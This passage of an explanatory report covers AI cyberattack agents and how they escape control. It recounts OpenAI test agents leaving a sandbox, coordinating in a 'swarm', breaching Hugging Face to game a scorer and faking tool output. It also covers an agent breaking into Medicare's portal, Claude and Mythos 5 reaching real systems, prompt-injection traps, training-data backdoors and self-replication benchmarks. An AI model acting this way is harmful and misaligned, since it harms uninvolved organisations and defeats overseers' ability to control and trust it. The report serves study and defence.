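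The two larger ranges are more informative. In the two-organisation network, the defenders noticed the attack after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later, and the attacker spent six more hours looking for a way around the block. On the company network, the defenders changed every domain password but did not change the default login on the monitoring system, which had recorded the commands that set the new passwords. The attacker logged in, read an administrator's new password and took over the domain. A smaller defensive model spotted the attacker there in about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus, but locked itself out of its own machine in the fourth hour.

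These defenders had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and every administrator password. Each result on the larger ranges comes from a single defended run, and some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the smaller model. Even so, tripling the attack time on the company network is useful because it gives human staff most of a working day to step in.

Defensive agents that can take fewer actions do less damage when they are wrong. The one in *PocketAgents* (2026) could only block network connections. In 13 of 18 trials, it confined a simulated attack to the first machine, with no files stolen, between 26 and 76 seconds after its model received the first prompt. Every block was against the attacker's server. However, the attack used one fixed server address, and an attacker that changes addresses would be harder to cut off.

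*BlueSTAR* (2026) combines fixed rules with a model on live office and industrial test networks. The rules deal with unmistakable threats within a set time, and the model connects weaker clues from different machines. The model contained attacks that the rules alone could not, without making the rules less effective. It needed other software to condense the security logs first, because the raw logs were too large and noisy for a model to reason about.

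Some of the best evidence that commercial products can stop an autonomous attacker comes from early trials by Prinos and Brush, who wanted to study how defensive agents configure Microsoft Defender, a widely used security product. Their attacker was NodeZero, an autonomous penetration tester. Defender's automatic response locked accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero's attempts at credential theft and lateral movement, so several runs in a row produced almost no results. The researchers had to clear Defender's alerts between runs to get a usable attack. The accumulated alerts had made Defender more likely to treat activity as an attack, so a first attack on a quiet network might get further. Prinos and Brush work for NodeZero's maker, which makes their account of its failures more credible.

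An attacker could use automatic defences to cause an outage without breaking in, if a few suspicious requests are enough to make a defensive agent block a supplier or lock the payroll account. The wholesaler might therefore let software isolate a laptop automatically but require a phone call before it disconnects the file server.

### Cutting off an agent's supplies

An attack agent needs a model and a computer, and usually money to pay for them. Revoking stolen keys and banning accounts already interrupts attackers, but usually only until they find replacements. Cloud providers could do more before an attack, since most check little more than whether a new customer's payment works. The HACCA report proposes stronger identity checks for computing, and rules that let only registered agents make large payments or convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Nobody has shown that such checks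 would stop an attack agent, and they would add paperwork for every lawful customer. Criminals could also move to unregulated exchanges or to hijacked servers that need no account.

Governments can also clean up hijacked machines. The US Justice Department has used a search warrant to remove malware from hundreds of victims' systems. Removing an agent spread across several countries would require cooperation from each of them, and switching off a shared server also cuts off its innocent users.

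Another defence is prompt injection, which works because an agent reads whatever its target sends back and may mistake text in it for instructions. In late 2024 two research teams separately put such text in decoys, one to make agents reveal themselves and the other to make them sabotage their own attacks. NebuSec later used traps to take control of ARTEX's environment.

A trap that damages the attacker's machine can hurt an earlier victim if the attacker is working from that victim's computer. The agents in the six-hour credential theft, for example, ran in a victim's cloud. Pasquini and colleagues consider methods that take over the attacker's machine unsuitable for general use because they can amount to hacking back. Developers are also training models to ignore instructions hidden in data, since the same weakness endangers ordinary users, so traps that rely on such instructions will probably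 become less effective with each generation of models. False files and fake responses may remain effective for longer, because they only require the agent to accept false information.

### Should defenders train attack agents?

Zhuo and colleagues argue that AI developers should build attacking agents themselves, much as companies have long paid penetration testers to attack them. They want developers to build better tests of the whole attack lifecycle, train specialised agents to find and exploit flaws, and confine those agents to audited cyber ranges. Developers would then use the findings to train agents that can only defend. The paper argues that criminals with open-weight models will build attacking agents anyway, so holding back would leave only the defenders unprepared.

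One objection is that the agents, or the knowledge of how to build them, could leak. For years, criminals have used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks. Another objection is that test ranges may not contain the agents. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking test. It had run one challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. A laboratory without AISI's years of experience testing hacking agents might have taken longer to notice.

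The two sides also disagree about whether good defence requires offensive skill, and the evidence is mixed. The smaller model in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* captured no flags when it attacked the simulated networks of up to 30 machines, but it matched Opus when defending two of them. The UK government's teams also found that many models close to the frontier scanned code about as well as the best. But on the company network, where defenders had to anticipate what the attacker would try, the smaller model lost as many machines as were lost with no defender.

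Organisations have a strong case for attacking their own systems with existing models, because the government trial found serious flaws cheaply. The case for training new models specifically to attack is weaker, at least until laboratories can show that their test ranges can contain those models.

### Hospitals and utilities

Many of these measures assume that someone is free to carry them out. A hospital can't restart its patient monitors whenever a patch comes out, and a water company may need months to check that an update won't disturb its pumps. Haigh's advice to disconnect equipment that nobody can patch is hard to follow if it is a hospital's only scanner.

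Cheaper testing only partly solves this. A human-led penetration test can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and an agent may do much of the work for far less, but a hospital with two IT staff would still have only those two people to fix a longer list of problems. The HACCA report therefore recommends tools for the later stages, which would list what an organisation owns, predict whether a patch will break anything and pick the few patches that matter most. It predicts that companies will underinvest in these tools because the organisations that need them have little money, so it proposes that governments and charities fund them.

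Until such tools exist, separating parts of the network is probably the best use of a small budget. A hospital can connect an old scanner only to the computers that store its images, and require a passkey to log in to those computers. The scanner's flaw remains unfixed, but an agent that breaks into a computer at the reception desk has no direct path to the scanner.

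## Could an attack agent escape its operators' control?

Prosecuting a criminal or revoking their API key stops an attack only if the attacking agent still depends on that person. Operators lose control of an attack agent when it keeps doing things they didn't choose and they can't correct or stop it. Several AI agents have already gone far beyond their tasks, but none is known to have become an independent attacker, which would take much more.

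People lost control of attacks long before AI agents existed. In June 2017, attackers hid a self-spreading program, NotPetya, in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian companies used. The US and British governments blame Russian military intelligence. The program spread abroad through the networks of multinational companies, crippled the Danish shipping firm Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, and even hit Rosneft, a Russian state oil company. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya only followed its programmed instructions, so the attackers either misjudged how far it would spread or didn't care. An AI agent could also choose victims its operators hadn't considered when they launched it.

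### Three ways to lose an agent

A HACCA is an agent that can run a whole sophisticated campaign unsupervised. The report that introduced the concept gives three ways operators could lose control of such an agent: misalignment, sabotage, and failures that spread among many agents.

Misalignment here means the agent pursues the wrong goal. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), warns of "specification gaming", in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. Suppose a criminal wants a small, quiet theft and sends an agent into the dental wholesaler's network to collect as many customer records as possible. The wholesaler has a few thousand, but one of its passwords opens a payment company's database with millions. The agent takes those too, and the theft triggers a national investigation into the criminal.

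In sabotage, an adversary turns the agent against its operators. One method is to plant material in the model's training data so that a particular phrase later triggers hidden behaviour. Research by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in 2025 suggested that such poisoning may be easier than people had believed. Another method is to feed the agent false instructions while it works, as NebuSec's traps did to ARTEX. The HACCA report recommends that governments build in emergency controls, such as a hidden command that disables the agent. Such a command would help an operator who has lost control, but anyone who stole it could also use it.

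In the third route, agents that would each behave acceptably alone can copy one another's mistakes or treat another agent's suggestion as an order. This can happen without a bad goal or an adversary. One incident in July 2026 provided evidence on both this route and misalignment.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a flag. Most of the agents ran on a research prototype that was not built to cause harm and that OpenAI never intended to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained the prototype to persist and to work with other agents, among other things, and ran the test without the usual safeguards to see the most it could do.

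Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access, but all of them could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. In May, during training, one agent left a note there asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by the end of the month some had used the same service to reach the internet. An internal team saw this, but the leaders who later handled the security response didn't know how significant it was. In late June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents overloaded the service. OpenAI repaired it, which also wiped the messages, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. A day later the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

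The agents had a reason to look for shortcuts, because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These tasks made up about a fifth of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join in.

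METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a general method for working out the flags without doing the tasks. However, the paper that describes ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had found each flag. They inferred that Hugging Face might host useful material. Many joined the later attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, while others were looking for genuine solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the flags were found, so attacking another company did not raise the agents' scores.

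Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and combined them with previously unknown flaws in the company's systems. They ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrative access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's forensic summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), counts about 17,600 recovered actions. Fortune (2026) reported that most of them failed.

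Hugging Face caught the intrusion with the help of AI that sorts its security alerts. It closed the flaws used for entry, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the case to law enforcement. Safeguards on commercial models had blocked its attempts to analyse the attack logs because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. When Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, the company still didn't know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July because agents were by then attacking its research network. OpenAI connected this to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

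### How the agents influenced one another

The agents had separate tasks and no instruction to cooperate, but they divided up the work and began to call themselves a "swarm". One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task and paused. Another agent, which had no authority over it, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

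That exchange also suggests a risk of sabotage. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals passed on by other agents, so an outsider who could write to the board might have directed some of them just as easily. Nobody has reported that an outsider did so.

Some agents refused to join the attack. A few called it unethical in their reasoning and left, and others took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. This is mildly encouraging, but 700 agents took part, and one agent's refusal didn't prevent the next from picking up the same work.

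Greenblatt reports that in more than 7% of the transcripts, agents deliberately faked the output of a tool. The fakes were obvious tests of the technique, mostly meant to fool the automated scorer, and rarely seemed meant to deceive people. Still, criminals who run attack agents unattended can often learn what an agent did only from its own records.

### What this implies for agents built to attack

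The incident is strong evidence that a capable agent can attack something other than its assigned target. OpenAI had told the agents to attack particular programs inside a test, but they attacked a real company because they expected it to help. The incident is also good evidence that a sandbox can fail when its designers trust one shared service too much.

The incident is much weaker evidence that an agent would turn against its operators to become independent. As far as the published accounts show, the agents were still pursuing the score that OpenAI had trained and tested them on. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but they relied on the company for about 1,300 transcripts and did not check its account of the security breach.

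Criminals' agents would be more likely to stray in one respect, because a criminal who has worked to remove a model's restraints is unlikely to put them back. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software from its public products could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. But most criminals can't afford to run a thousand agents for days with very large reasoning budgets, which OpenAI found were a major cause of the behaviour. A criminal might also not notice a stray attack, or might welcome it.

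OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It encrypted the prototype and restricted access to it, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but that claim is about the current system, which OpenAI has had the chance to improve with hindsight.

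### Medicare and the supply-chain tests

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was researching health spending rather than taking a hacking test. In June 2026, it got around the access controls on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. It opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. The portal held aggregate statistics, and neither the government nor OpenAI found evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. In September, investigators were still checking three other health and crime-statistics systems.

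The Indian Express' *An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. Why does it matter?* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the purpose seemed benign and nothing suggested foreign involvement. OpenAI said the agent had been answering questions in an internal evaluation and had taken actions the company did not intend. The technical damage was far smaller than at Hugging Face, but the case is better evidence of misalignment because nobody had asked this agent to break into anything.

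News reports called it possibly the first time an AI agent had hacked a government website. A criminal had already used Claude Code against government bodies in 2025, so it could be a first only for agents that nobody sent to attack. The delay is more worrying, because OpenAI noticed the breach in August but didn't tell Australia until 10 September. Australia's own systems had missed it, and Albanese said the investigation would look into why, according to The Times of Israel's *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked government medical website*.

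In four incidents at Anthropic, Claude attacked real systems while taking a hacking test. It did so partly because people had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the internet. This makes the incidents weaker evidence of misalignment. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

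Other tests have looked at supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with software or a supplier that the real target trusts. NotPetya began this way. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts such results with OpenAI's description of Astra as better aligned. OpenAI had found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be right, because a model can break rules less often overall but break one particular rule more often.

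A different model has tried a supply-chain attack outside a simulation. During AISI's July incident, test agents acted on the live internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 opened a GitHub account and began trying to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project, according to the technical paper that Simon Willison quotes on his blog. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. AISI couldn't tell how far the model recognised that it was dealing with a real person.

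### Who is responsible?

Anti-hacking laws assume a human hacker. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and no person at OpenAI intended to break into Hugging Face, as Mondaq points out. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats a company's liability under the Act for its agent's actions as an open question. In Britain, the law firm Mishcon de Reya says the Computer Misuse Act 1990 may not cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a harmful system.

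It is also unclear whether developers must report such incidents. California, New York and Illinois have laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", but LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks it far from clear that the Hugging Face breach met the laws' definitions.

The operator of an attack agent has a weaker excuse. Schneier compares the Hugging Face case with the Morris worm. A US court convicted the worm's author, Robert Morris, under the same Act. Morris said he had not meant to cause damage, but an appeals court held that intending the unauthorised access was enough. Someone who sends an agent into the wholesaler's network clearly intends that access too. It is harder to say whether the same intent covers the payment company, which the agent attacked without being told to.

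### What independence would take

To survive without its operators, an agent would need all the abilities that let a HACCA sustain itself: obtaining computing power and money, coordinating its copies and avoiding shutdown. It would also have to adapt as defenders respond.

In July the agents coordinated through a message board, which they rebuilt after OpenAI wiped it. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. But OpenAI was paying for all the computing. The agents used Hugging Face's servers to run commands and pass on data, while the models stayed on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI's account mentions no attempt to copy the models' weights elsewhere.

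AISI's RepliBench, from April 2025, tests the missing abilities separately. Its 86 tasks cover obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, installing the copy on new computers and keeping it running there. The best of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but on only nine with the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud servers and copy weights with simple protection, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

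The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. A task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, whereas a real agent might expose itself on the first failure. The weights had little protection. The researchers had also divided the problem into pieces, so no model had to complete the whole sequence. But the models are now well over a year old, and agents have since become much better at long tasks, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current models could do.

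AISI has since tested how well agents can explore their surroundings. In April 2026 it reported that an OpenClaw agent in one of its sandboxes had identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, even though AISI had taken steps to prevent this. Such knowledge would help an agent escape, but the agent would still need another computer to run on.

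An agent running on an open-weight model has an easier start, because it can download its own weights instead of stealing them. Money may not be a great obstacle. AISI estimates that 100 million tokens from GLM-5.2 cost $46, so an agent that used that many each day would cost about $1,400 a month. In the 2025 extortion case, the criminal's smallest ransom demand was $75,000, which would pay for more than four years. The agent would still have to collect the ransom, convert it and find a provider that accepted it, and those steps involve the identity checks that models failed in RepliBench.

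### From one escape to a lasting population

A single copy that survives for a while isn't yet a self-sustaining adversary. Whether copies can multiply depends on a number that also appears in the study of epidemics:

R = new working copies per day × days until someone removes a copy

If a copy makes one successor every 20 days on average and defenders remove it after 10, then R, the average number of successors per copy, is 0.5. One escaped copy then leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 copies, including itself, before the line dies out. If copies last 30 days, R is 1.5 and the population can grow. Even then, if successors appear at random times, the chance of the line dying out is about 42% when it starts with one copy and about 1 in 6,000 when it starts with ten. These inputs are invented, since nobody has measured either rate for an AI agent.

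| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Leave a sandbox | Observed at OpenAI |
| Break into an organisation that nobody chose as a target | Observed at Hugging Face and Medicare |
| Coordinate with other agents and recover from a partial clean-up | Observed at OpenAI |
| Install a working copy of its model elsewhere | Tested in parts, with simple security |
| Pay for its own computing | Tested in parts; Symantec captured an agent designed to steal it, with unknown success |
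| Pursue its own aims for months without an operator | Conjecture |
| Make copies faster than defenders remove them | Conjecture |

The HACCA report considers this kind of escape unlikely for early systems. A rogue agent would have to support itself and stay focused on its own objectives while its operators, its victims and governments worked against it. A weakness in any of these areas could end the attempt. Early agents would probably also be noisy, as attack agents are now, and defenders would have equally good models and far more computing power.

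The events of July partly support this view. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use of the prototype, which it could do because it owned the computers. But the agents had been active on the new message board for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to them, and the Medicare breach went unnoticed for about two months. The case for containment therefore seems reasonably strong for agents that depend on one company's servers. It is weaker for an open-weight model running on hijacked machines in several countries, where no single owner can switch off every copy. The HACCA report also warns that the shift to agents that don't need their operators may be hard to anticipate.
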